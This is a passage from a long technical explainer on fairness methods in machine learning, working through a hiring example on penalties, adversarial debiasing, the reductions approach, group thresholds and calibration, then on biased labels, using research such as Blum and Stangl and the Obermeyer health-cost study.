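In its simplest form, in-processing adds a penalty, so that training minimizes

prediction error + λ × gap between groups.

The employer's current model makes 410 mistakes on 2,000 people, an error of 20.5%, and has a gap of 10 points in true positive rates. Suppose another model has an error of 22% and a gap of 2 points. Training with a penalty of λ times the gap would select the second model if 0.22 + 0.02λ is less than 0.205 + 0.10λ, which requires λ to be above about 0.19. With a constraint, the employer instead sets the largest gap it will accept. A limit of 5 points would rule out the current model, however accurate it was.

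The gap is hard to minimize directly. A selection rate changes only when somebody crosses the threshold, so a small change to the model usually has no effect on it but occasionally makes it jump. Most training algorithms improve a model in small steps and need a measure that changes smoothly. The methods that Pessach and Shmueli review therefore use substitutes for the gap. One penalizes mutual information, a measure of how much the predictions reveal about group membership. Another limits the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the decision boundary.

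These substitutes can miss part of the problem. Zero covariance means only that the groups have the same average distance from the boundary, so their selection rates can still differ, as in the prototype example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys exact solvers, which handle discrete choices directly and can certify that a solution is optimal, but large problems remain difficult for them.

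Training needs the groups to compute the penalty, but nobody computes it for a new applicant.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training replaces the fixed penalty with a second model. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor together with an adversary that predicts a person's group from the predictor's output. The predictor is trained both to predict the label and to increase the adversary's error.

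The adversary's inputs determine the fairness definition. If it receives only the prediction, the predictor can defeat it by making predictions that carry no information about group, which is demographic parity. If it also receives the recorded label, the target becomes equalized odds. A model that predicts the supervisors' ratings perfectly meets equalized odds but not demographic parity. Group 1 has more good ratings, so the predictions help an adversary infer group unless it also receives the ratings themselves. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people with a positive label.

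Training adjusts the predictor's internal settings in small steps. Let g_P be the gradient of the predictor's loss, which is the direction of change that would increase its errors fastest, and g_A the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same settings. At each step, training subtracts a small multiple of

g_P − proj(g_P onto g_A) − α g_A.

The g_P term makes the predictor more accurate. The projection removes any part of that step that would affect the adversary, so improving the predictor doesn't also help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's predictions worse, and α controls how strongly.

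In an artificial example, the group r is 0 or 1, and a useful measurement u averages one point higher in group 1. An ordinary model scores people by roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. The model trained for demographic parity uses 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. This formula subtracts the group difference from the measurement, and the result, u − r, has the same distribution in both groups.

This model needs r at decision time. Zhang and colleagues usually give the predictor group membership but say that this isn't necessary. Without r, the predictor in the example would have to discard most of the information in u.

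The proof that adversarial training reaches the chosen fairness definition assumes that training converges and that the adversary's loss has a convenient shape. The paper acknowledges that neural networks mostly do not meet these assumptions. On census income data, the method still brought the groups' error rates to within about 1% of each other.

### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training problems, each with different weights on the examples. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can solve these problems, and it doesn't need group membership or the fairness definition as input.

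With demographic parity, for example, the aim is to minimize errors while keeping each group's selection rate within ε of the overall rate. The method gives every person in the training data a penalty for a no and a penalty for a yes. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but the method adds a group-specific amount δ to the penalty for a yes. These amounts balance across the groups, so that P(A = 1)δ₁ + P(A = 2)δ₂ = 0. With groups of equal size, the employer might use δ₁ = 0.1 and δ₂ = −0.1.

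| | Cost of a no | Cost of a yes | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, good rating | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Group 1, no good rating | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Group 2, good rating | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Group 2, no good rating | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each person's weight is the difference between the costs of a yes and a no, and the label used in training is the answer with the lower cost. Here that answer is always the recorded label, so these added costs amount to reweighing. If δ₂ were −1.2, a yes for a badly rated person in group 2 would cost −0.2, which is less than a no, and the method would in effect relabel that person.

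Nobody knows the right surcharges in advance, so the method searches for them:

1. Start with neutral multipliers, one for each fairness constraint, and convert them into costs.
2. Train a classifier on the weighted data.
3. Measure how far the classifier violates each constraint.
4. Raise the multipliers of the violated constraints, recalculate the costs and train again.
5. Stop when the average of all the classifiers so far is close enough to the best solution.

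Each constraint k has a running total θ_k. After every round, the method adds to it the size of the violation times a step size, and the next multiplier is

λ_k = B × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)),

where B limits the sum of the multipliers. This update gives the exponentiated gradient algorithm its name. Agarwal and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which one player picks classifiers to reduce the total cost and the other picks multipliers to punish unfairness. The average of their choices approaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing.

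The result is a randomized classifier, which makes each decision using one of the trained classifiers, drawn at random. This can achieve a balance that none of them achieves alone. For example, if one classifier selects 50% of group 1 and 46% of group 2, and another selects 47% and 51%, using each half the time selects 48.5% of both groups.

Randomizing has practical drawbacks. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) points out that a loan applicant could reapply until the answer changed. The system must also store all the intermediate models, which *FIFA* (2022) describes as less feasible when the models are very large.

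Grid search avoids both problems. It tries a range of surcharges, trains one classifier for each and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. With two groups, demographic parity requires searching over one number, because δ₁ determines δ₂, and equalized odds requires searching over two. With four groups, they require three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too many for grid search.

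For equalized odds, the added penalty depends on the label as well as the group. The reweighing weights of 0.83 and 1.25 are one possible setting of these penalties. Agarwal and colleagues remark that reweighing, though meant for demographic parity, matches their search for equalized odds. This is consistent with the earlier example, where reweighing equalized error rates but not selection rates.

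The method can also target equal opportunity, or equal false positive rates alone. It can't target predictive parity or calibration, because its constraints must compare averages over fixed sets of people, such as everyone in group 2 with a good rating. Predictive parity compares the people whom the classifier selects, and that set changes with the classifier.

The finished classifier can run without the sensitive attribute A because group membership affects only the costs used in training. The classifier takes only the features X as input. In training it learns which features go with a lower cost for a yes, and it doesn't need the costs to score a new applicant. Those features may well be proxies for group, and a classifier that relies on proxies is less precise than one that is given the group itself. A developer may include A among the features, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their experiments,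 but doesn't have to.

The method needs recorded labels even for demographic parity, because it minimizes errors against them. It also needs enough training examples in each group. The fairness guarantee for new applicants improves roughly with the square root of that number, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples. For equalized odds, the method needs enough examples with each label in each group. The permitted gap between groups also depends on how the software defines it. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) explains that in the AIF360 toolkit, two groups can differ by up to twice the chosen bound. If each must be within 2 points of the overall rate, they can be 4 points apart.

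### Adjusting the decisions of a finished model

Post-processing can achieve demographic parity simply by ranking the members of each group by score and selecting the top 46.5% of each. This requires no labels beyond those used to train the model, but choosing the common selection rate that gives the highest accuracy would require more labels.

Equalized odds is harder because two rates have to match at once. Hardt and colleagues first consider a model that outputs only yes or no. The employer can change its decisions with two probabilities per group: a, the chance of a final yes when the model says yes, and b, the chance when the model says no. The new rates are

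TPR′ = a × TPR + b × (1 − TPR)

FPR′ = a × FPR + b × (1 − FPR).

On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, the attainable points fill a four-sided region as a and b vary between 0 and 1. Its corners correspond to rejecting everyone, accepting everyone, following the model and always doing the opposite of the model. Each group has its own region. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both regions.

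The employer's model has rates of 80% and 20% in group 1, and 70% and 15% in group 2. Neither of these points lies inside the other group's region. The employer therefore looks for the four probabilities that give the fewest errors while satisfying

0.80a₁ + 0.20b₁ = 0.70a₂ + 0.30b₂ (equal true positive rates)

0.20a₁ + 0.80b₁ = 0.15a₂ + 0.85b₂ (equal false positive rates).

This is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns, and computers can solve it quickly. The solution is a₁ = 0.887, b₁ = 0, a₂ = 1 and b₂ = 0.032, so the employer randomly rejects 11.3% of the people the model selected in group 1 and randomly accepts 3.2% of the people the model rejected in group 2. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 71.0% and a false positive rate of 17.7%.

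Errors rise from 410 to about 468. About 54 well-rated people in group 1 now get a no instead of a yes, while only about four in group 2 gain a yes, so the groups are now equal mainly because the employer treats group 1 worse.

Scores allow a better solution. As the employer lowers the threshold, each group's true and false positive rates trace a curve, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Wherever the two groups' curves meet, the employer can achieve equalized odds without randomizing. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold for group 2 gave it a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the same as group 1. That solution makes 400 errors and leaves group 1's rates unchanged.

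Real curves may not meet at any useful point. The employer can then randomize between two thresholds in a group, accepting everyone above the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and accepting those in between with a fixed probability. This lets the employer reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve. The best equalized odds solution lies on the edge of the area that all the groups can reach, so the group for which the model works worst limits the result for everyone.

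Equal opportunity doesn't require randomization if the groups' ROC curves are continuous, because the employer can pick a true positive rate and find the threshold that gives it in each group.

Fitting the adjustment requires the model's output, the group and the recorded label for each past case. Applying it requires the output and the group. Neither step uses the features. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible prediction from the features and group together, the adjusted rule is the most accurate one that satisfies equalized odds. They also show that a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal rule.

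### Allowing a small gap

Exact equality between groups can make predictions much less accurate, and many employers would accept a small difference. Popular software lacked an efficient way to find the best adjustment that allows a small difference, so Cruz and Hardt (2023) provided one in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*.

Their program gives each group its own point within its own region, instead of forcing all the groups onto one. For every pair of groups, it requires

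|TPR₁ − TPR₂| ≤ r and |FPR₁ − FPR₂| ≤ r,

where r is the largest gap allowed. It then minimizes the total cost of errors, weighting each group by its number of people with positive and negative labels. This is still a linear program. Setting r = 0 gives the original method, and a very large r removes the fairness requirement.

If the employer has only yes-or-no outputs, the results are as follows.

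| Largest gap allowed | Group 1: true / false positive rate | Group 2: true / false positive rate | Errors among 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% / 20% | 70% / 15% | 410 |
| 5 points | 75% / 18.75% | 70% / 15% | 435 |
| None | 71.0% / 17.7% | 71.0% / 17.7% | 468 |

Allowing a gap of 5 points avoids more than half of the extra errors. The employer still has to reject some people in group 1 at random, but its decisions for group 2 don't change. If the employer has scores, it may not have to randomize. Cruz and Hardt show an example in which exact equalized odds requires randomization, but allowing a gap of 5 points doesn't.

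### Calibrating each group separately

Predictive parity requires a different adjustment, because a yes must be equally reliable in both groups. The employer can begin by calibrating the score separately for each group. To do this, the employer takes labelled records that the model was not trained on, sorts each group's records by score, and replaces each score with the share of people in that group with similar scores who received good ratings.

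Suppose that among people who scored about 0.7, 75% of those in group 1 and 60% of those in group 2 had a good rating. The system then changes a score of 0.7 to 0.75 for applicants in group 1 and to 0.60 for applicants in group 2. The system needs each applicant's group membership and enough labelled records from each group at each score, which are harder to get for small groups.

Calibration alone does not ensure predictive parity, as Chouldechova pointed out, but it makes parity easier to reach because the expected share of good ratings among selected people equals their average score. The employer can raise group 2's threshold until the average score of those selected from group 2 reaches group 1's 85.7%. Pessach and Shmueli's survey also includes a threshold method whose targets include predictive parity.

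Calibration can hurt group 2 even before its threshold rises. With a common threshold of 0.7, an applicant in group 2 whose original score is just above 0.7 would be accepted before calibration but rejected after it.

### What each mechanism needs

All of these models need labels for training, so the labels column shows only whether the fairness step itself uses them. The table doesn't cover tuning and audits, which also need group membership.

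| Mechanism | Definitions it can target | Does the fairness step use labels? | Group membership in training or fitting | Group membership at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Demographic parity | Yes, and changes them | Yes | No |
| Reweighing | Demographic parity, approximately | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feature repair | Demographic parity, four-fifths ratio | No | Yes | Yes, except in group-blind versions |
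| Learned fair representations | Demographic parity; adversarial versions also equal opportunity and equalized odds | Yes | Yes | Only if the mapping differs by group |
| Penalty or constraint | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, usually through a substitute measure | Yes for error rates, no for selection rates | Yes | Only if the model takes it as an input |
| Adversarial training | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Yes for error rates, no for selection rates | Yes | Only if the model takes it as an input |
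| Reductions | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Yes | Yes | Only if the model takes it as an input |
| Group thresholds for equal selection rates | Demographic parity | No, unless the employer wants the most accurate common rate | Yes | Yes |
| Group thresholds or randomized decisions for equal error rates | Equal opportunity, equalized odds, exactly or within a gap r | Yes | Yes | Yes |
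| Separate calibration, with group thresholds if needed | Calibration within groups, predictive parity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

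## What can be done when the recorded labels are biased?

Most fairness mechanisms use the recorded labels to decide how much to correct, and the employer's labels are supervisors' opinions. Label bias means that errors in the labels are more frequent for one group or go in different directions for different groups. If supervisors rated group 2 too harshly and the employer equalizes error rates, the rates it equalizes may be wrong. How wrong depends on what kind of mistake the supervisors made.

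### True rates and recorded rates

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in group 2 do the job well, but supervisors gave 100 of them, one in five, a bad rating. Suppose also that these mistakes were unrelated to people's features, and that every other rating is correct, including all those in group 1.

The model uses only the features, so it treats the 100 underrated people like the other 400 good workers. It selected 280 of those 400, or 70%, so it would also have selected about 70 of the 100. The employer counted these 70 as mistakes because they have bad ratings. The model selected 90 badly rated people in total, so only about 20 of the group's 500 bad workers were selected.

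| | Group 1 | Group 2, original model: ratings | Group 2, original model: truth | Group 2, after equalized odds: ratings | Group 2, after equalized odds: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Selected people who are good | 85.7% | 75.7% | 94.6% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
| Errors among 1,000 people | 200 | 210 | 170 | 200 | 140 |

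The true positive rate is the same whether the employer measures it against the ratings or against true performance, because the people with good ratings are a random sample of the good workers. An employer that enforces equal opportunity on these ratings therefore also achieves it for true performance.

Equalized odds does not hold for the true labels. Measured against the ratings, both groups have a false positive rate of 20%, but group 2's actual rate is 8%. The employer could also try to correct a gap that doesn't exist. If a model had an actual true positive rate of 80% and an actual false positive rate of 20% in both groups, group 2's false positive rate measured against the ratings would be 30%, and the employer would conclude that the model was too generous to that group.

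Enforcing predictive parity is worse, because it moves the threshold in the wrong direction. Judged by the supervisors' ratings, the original model's recommendations are right 75.7% of the time for group 2 and 85.7% for group 1. The true figure for group 2 is 94.6%. An employer that raised group 2's threshold to close the apparent gap would reject more good workers from the group its supervisors already underrate.

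The general relationship is simple. If m is the share of badly rated people who are really good workers, then

recorded FPR = m × true TPR + (1 − m) × true FPR.

For group 2, m is 100/600, or one sixth, and the original model's 15% is one sixth of 70% plus five sixths of 4%.

Equal opportunity fails in the same way if supervisors are too lenient. Suppose that 500 people in group 1 do the job well, and supervisors gave good ratings to 100 of the other 500, again regardless of features. The model selects 480 of the 600 people with good ratings, which is the recorded true positive rate of 80%. It also selects 20% of the people with bad ratings, so about 20 of the 480 would be overrated people. The other 460 are good workers, so the actual true positive rate is 92%. Raising group 2's rate to 80% would leave it 12 percentage points below group 1's.

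The result also fails when rating errors depend on features. For example, supervisors may have marked down good workers in group 2 who had taken career breaks, and the model may give such people low scores too. If it selects only 30 of the 100 underrated people, the true positive rate for group 2 is 62%, although the rate calculated from the ratings is still 70%. The employer can't determine from the ratings alone which of these cases applies.

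### When equal opportunity recovers the best rule

In the original example, the fairness step also improves the model by reducing the true errors in group 2 from 170 to 140. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, training on biased data with an equal opportunity constraint produces the rule that is most accurate on the true labels.

The model starts with the most accurate rule that could be built from the features for each group. These rules select the same share of both groups and are wrong about the same fraction η of people in each, at random. The training data are correct for group 1 but can be biased in two ways for group 2. Records may be missing, so that a good worker's record stays in the data with probability β₊ and anyone else's with probability β₋. Supervisors may also give a bad rating, with probability ν, to each good worker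 whose record remains.

To see how training goes wrong, suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the best rule selects 500 from each and has an error rate of 20%. No records are missing, but supervisors wrongly label 40% of the good workers in group 2 as bad.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, truth | Group 2, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule says yes: good | 400 | 400 | 240 |
| Best rule says yes: not good | 100 | 100 | 260 |
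| Best rule says no: good | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Best rule says no: not good | 400 | 400 | 440 |

A model trained only for accuracy will reject everyone in group 2. Even among the 500 people the best rule would select, bad ratings outnumber good ones 260 to 240, so rejecting them all produces fewer recorded errors than selecting them.

With an equal opportunity constraint, the model can't reject everyone in group 2 unless it also rejects everyone in group 1. That would avoid 20 recorded errors in group 2 but add 300 in group 1. Training therefore picks the best rule, which meets the constraint because it selects 80% of the people with good ratings in each group (400 of 500 and 240 of 300).

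In general, the result holds if two inequalities do. With s as group 2's share of the population, they are

(1 − s)(1 − 2η) + s[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − s)(1 − 2η) + s[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The upper inequality means that the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the lower one means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. Blum and Stangl show that the best rule needs to be compared only with these two alternatives, because the number of errors changes linearly between each of them and the best rule. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.28 and 0.68.

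The conditions are easy to meet when group 1 is large and correctly labelled. If group 2 is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the conditions hold unless supervisors mark down every good worker in group 2.

Equalized odds fails here because it excludes the best rule. Measured against the ratings, that rule has a false positive rate of 20% in group 1 (100 of 500) but 37% in group 2 (260 of 700). When records are missing but the remaining labels are right, this problem disappears and equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity.

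Reweighting gives good ratings in group 2 enough extra weight to match group 1's ratio of good to bad. In the example, each would count 2.33 times, and training would then find the best rule. But reweighting can fail when the data have both missing records and wrong labels. Suppose 300 of 1,200 people in group 2 are good workers, two thirds of the other 900 are missing from the data, and supervisors mark down half of the good workers. The data then contain 150 good ratings among 600 people. That is 25%, which is the true base rate in both groups, so reweighting changes nothing. Half of the good workers still have bad ratings, and with slightly more bias the model would reject the whole group.

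Demographic parity is a less clear case. Blum and Stangl give an example in which half of group 2's good workers are missing from the data. The best rule then selects half of group 1 but only a third of the remaining records in group 2, so requiring equal selection rates on those records rules it out. They say demographic parity has similar trouble with wrong labels, but that claim seems too strong for their own model. Wrong labels don't change who is in the data, so the best rule still selects 500 people from each group, and rejecting everyone would again save 20 errors and add 300.

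In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) derive an exact condition for demographic parity. If no records are missing, this condition reduces to the one for equal opportunity.

| Method | Records missing | Labels wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalized odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Can fail |
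| Demographic parity, checked on the training records | Fails | Works | Fails |

"Works" means that the method finds the best rule when the relevant conditions hold and data is unlimited. Blum and Stangl do not address how many records a real employer would need.

### How far the assumptions reach

The theorem assumes equal base rates, but in the employer's case 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 do the job well. Blum and Stangl admit that the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it for others, such as offences that different groups commit at similar rates even though the police arrest one group far more often.

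Part of the result holds even when base rates differ. Sharma and Deshpande show that if the bias has the form Blum and Stangl describe, any rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data also satisfies it on the true data. But the employer is no longer guaranteed the most accurate rule. If that rule has different true positive rates in the two groups, an equal opportunity constraint will exclude it even when every label is correct.

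Sharma and Deshpande also explain why the method works. If supervisors mark down one in five good workers in group 2, regardless of their features, everyone in that group has a recorded chance of a good rating equal to 0.8 times the true chance, so a true chance of 62.5% appears as 50%. People's ranking within the group doesn't change, so a lower threshold for group 2 can correct the bias. The rule must therefore be able to treat the groups differently, either by taking group membership as an input or by inferring it from the other features. Blum and Stangl make the same assumption.

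The 2024 paper extends the theorem by proving that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. It also allows some people to be harder to predict than others, as long as the best rule's chance of being wrong stays below a fixed limit under one half. For arbitrary data, it shows that if a model may decline to decide uncertain cases, the result still holds on the cases it does decide. Another version covers restricted types of model if small changes to the data would not change which rule is best.

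People may now vary in how predictable they are, but the method still assumes that supervisors mark down good workers in group 2 at the same rate whatever their features. This assumption matters most to the employer, and real supervisors may well violate it by being harsher on people with a foreign accent or a career break. The method also assumes that the best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the true labels. Sharma and Deshpande show that recurring bias can eventually make the method fail when a process repeatedly marks down good workers in group 2 and also loses records of people who aren't good at the job.

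### Correcting the labels with a model of the bias

Equal opportunity works without an estimate of how harsh the supervisors were. A more direct approach is to model how the bias arose and reverse it.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the people who assigned the labels were trying to be accurate. Of all the ways to label people with a given amount of bias, they chose the one closest to the truth, where "closest" refers to a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It follows that

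P(recorded label y | x) ∝ P(true label y | x) × exp(−Σₖ λₖ cₖ(x, y)),

where each cₖ expresses one fairness requirement and each λₖ measures how badly the labels violate it.

For demographic parity, this means the bias multiplies the odds of a good rating by the same number for everyone in a group. Suppose supervisors halve the odds for group 2. Someone with a true chance of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 2, a chance of 33%. Someone with a true chance of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, a chance of 82%. The borderline person loses a third of their chance and the stronger one loses less than a tenth, whereas in Blum and Stangl's model both would lose the same proportion. The Jiang and Nachum version seems more realistic for supervisors who rate obviously excellent workers fairly but are prejudiced in close cases, though an employer would have to check whether its supervisors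 behave this way.

To reverse the bias, the employer gives each good rating in group 2 twice the weight of a bad one. Among people with a recorded chance of 33%, the good and bad ratings then have equal total weight, which restores the true 50%. Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so the algorithm adjusts them over repeated rounds of training, much as the reductions method does. The finished model can likewise run without group membership.

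The algorithm's weakness is that it stops when the model satisfies the fairness definition, on the assumption that the true labels also satisfy it. An employer that chose demographic parity would be assuming that both groups contain the same share of good workers. If the true shares are 60% and 50%, the algorithm will overcorrect. Equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on the true labels, which are unknown, so Jiang and Nachum use an approximation based on group and recorded label.

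Across five standard datasets with four fairness definitions each, the method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons. But these datasets have no true labels, so errors can only be counted against the recorded ones. On a dataset used to predict which communities have high crime, enforcing demographic parity raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. That is a large loss of accuracy if the recorded labels are right. If they are as biased as the method assumes, some of those errors are corrections, but the data can't show how many.

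Jiang and Nachum therefore ran a test in which they knew the true labels. They took images of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on these labels classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.2% for their method and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. This is a large improvement, but they gave the method the proportion of images that should be twos, 10%. An employer rarely knows what proportion of workers are good.

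Instead of assuming that a fairness definition holds, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, ask the developer to state the error rates. ProbLog is a programming language for logical rules that hold with some probability. The employer could write a rule that a good worker in group 2 gets a bad rating with probability 0.2. During training, a neural network predicts the true label, and the rules convert this into a prediction of the recorded label:

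P(good rating) = h × (1 − p) + (1 − h) × q,

where h is the network's estimate that the person is good at the job, p is the probability that a good worker gets a bad rating, and q is the probability that a bad worker gets a good one. Training compares the result with the actual ratings. If 40% of people in group 2 with certain features have good ratings, p is 0.2 and q is zero, the network learns that h is 50%. After training, the employer drops the rules and uses h directly.

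Because the developer specifies the bias, the method can remove it and keep a real difference between the groups. In tests on artificial data where the groups truly differed, it came close to a model trained on the true labels, while methods that enforced equal selection rates removed the whole difference. Developers can also use the language to describe other kinds of bias. For example, days worked in the past three years may be a poor measure of job stability for women who took maternity leave.

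The network can't learn the error rates along with everything else. If 40% of workers have good ratings, it could be that 40% are good and supervisors were fair, or that 80% are good and supervisors marked down half of them. The employer needs outside knowledge of these rates, or a sample of people with both the usual rating and a trustworthy one. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that 184 truly good workers from group 2 would be enough to estimate p to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Getting within 5 points would take four times as many. In their tests, where the true rate was 30%, small mistakes in the assumed rate did little harm, but larger ones reduced accuracy.

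A trustworthy rating might come from a work-sample test or from a second supervisor who doesn't know the person's group. Either would cost much less than rating all 2,000 people again.

### Why biased labels mislead the evaluation too

Even an employer that finds a good correction may not recognise it. Suppose a new model raises the true positive rate in group 2 from 70% to 80% and the false positive rate from 4% to 11%. True errors fall from 170 to 155. But the new model selects more of the underrated good workers, and each of them counts as an error under the ratings. Recorded errors rise from 210 to 215, so an employer that tests both models against the ratings will keep the original model, even though it makes more true errors.

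Testing this on real people requires data with both biased and true labels, which is rare. Lenders and Calders (2022) created such a dataset in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*. They started with existing data about students' lives and study habits that records whether each student passed an exam, then asked participants to predict the students' grades from limited information. They expected the stereotype that boys are lazy to affect the predictions, which were indeed biased against male students.

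Lenders and Calders treat the exam results as the fair labels because every student, unlike a rejected job applicant, had the chance to show what they could do. This is reasonable, though exam results can reflect unequal schooling. Because the bias comes from real people's judgements, the data is more realistic than data whose labels a researcher changed at random.

Adriaensen and colleagues trained several methods on the biased labels for 856 students and tested them on the exam results. ProbLog4Fairness predicted the exam results better than relabelling and better than post-processing for equal selection rates. When they tested on the biased labels instead, the methods that were worse at predicting the exam results looked better. Most published comparisons of fairness mechanisms have only one set of labels, so they couldn't detect such a reversal.

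The student experiment gave ProbLog4Fairness an advantage, because its error rates were estimated from the true labels. It still did worse than a model trained on the exam results, and simpler versions with fewer error rates did better than the full one. This may be because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, too few to estimate reliably how often participants predicted a pass for someone who failed.

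The measured gap between groups can also be misleading. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline objects in images. They took 30,000 face images with labelled outlines and shrank the outlines for some of the women. They then measured how well the model's outlines overlapped with the labels for each sex.

| Share of women's images with shrunken outlines | Gap measured on the biased labels | Gap measured on the clean labels |
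|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An auditor who had only the biased labels would think the model had become slightly fairer, when the true gap had tripled. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". When more of the labels are wrong, the model learns to reproduce the errors, so its predictions match the labels again.

Standard fairness penalties didn't reduce the gap on the face images. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the true gap was 5.7 points with a penalty for equalized odds, 5.6 with one for demographic parity and 5.5 with no correction. On images of skin lesions, where annotators' styles really differed, the same penalties reduced the gap from 19.6 points to about 14.

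The paper's own method trains the model to learn a separate labelling style for each group, then produces every new outline in the style of the group with cleaner labels. This reduced the gap to 0.5 points for the faces and 6.7 for the skin lesions. The method can be used without knowing a new person's group, but somebody has to know which group's labels to trust, and if both groups' labels are biased, the method will reproduce the bias.

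Parikh and colleagues also propose a way to look for label bias without any clean labels. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and count the places where its confident predictions differ from the labels. The suspected error rate for women was 3.1% with no outlines shrunk, 9.3% when they shrank the outlines for a quarter of the women, and 15.0% when they did so for half. The rate for men stayed around 3%.

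The employer could similarly list people with bad ratings for whom the model confidently predicts good ones, and check whether group 2 is over-represented. The check becomes weaker when nearly all the labels in a group are wrong, because the model learns the errors. It also can't distinguish wrong labels from people who are harder to predict. In the skin lesion data, the suspected error rate was already twice as high for darker skin before the researchers changed anything, and either explanation could be right.

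### When the label measures the wrong thing

Accurate labels can still cause bias if they record something other than what the decision is about. In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year.

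The programme is for patients with complex health needs, but the tool predicts how much a patient will cost in the following year. Costs are easy to get from insurance claims, and sicker patients usually cost more. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered other patients above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

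The scores were nevertheless well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared predictions with the recorded label would have found almost nothing wrong. But accurate predictions of cost understated Black patients' need, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper attributes this gap to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

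No fairness constraint on the cost label was guaranteed to fix this. Equal opportunity, for example, would have required equal selection rates across racial groups among patients with high costs, but many of the Black patients who needed help didn't have high costs. The theorem about underrated workers may well not apply here, because it assumes that the errors don't depend on features, and distance from a clinic or type of insurance could easily affect both cost and the score.

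The researchers instead changed the label. They trained three new models in the same way, without race as a feature. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients with the top 3% of scores under the total cost model and 26.7% under the chronic conditions model. The chronic conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total cost model.

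The near doubling from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the more widely quoted estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the tool was meant to predict, information that no real tool has in advance.

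Human review reduced the bias much less. Doctors could consider patients who didn't qualify automatically, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random among those with similar scores, and 29.2% if the same number had been enrolled by predicted chronic conditions.

The new label counts only diagnosed chronic conditions, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may still look healthier than they are. But changing the label didn't require knowing group membership at decision time or adding a fairness constraint in training. The researchers needed race only to find the problem and check the result, though they also needed a better measure of health than cost.

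An employer faces the same choice when it decides what its screening model should predict. If the model predicts how long people stay in the job, and people in group 2 leave sooner because managers treat them badly, the model will screen out good workers in that group even though every label is correct.

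## What can be done when outcomes are missing?

The example so far has assumed that all 2,000 people have a rating, but a real employer wouldn't have ratings for the applicants it turned away.

### Selected, late and unobservable outcomes

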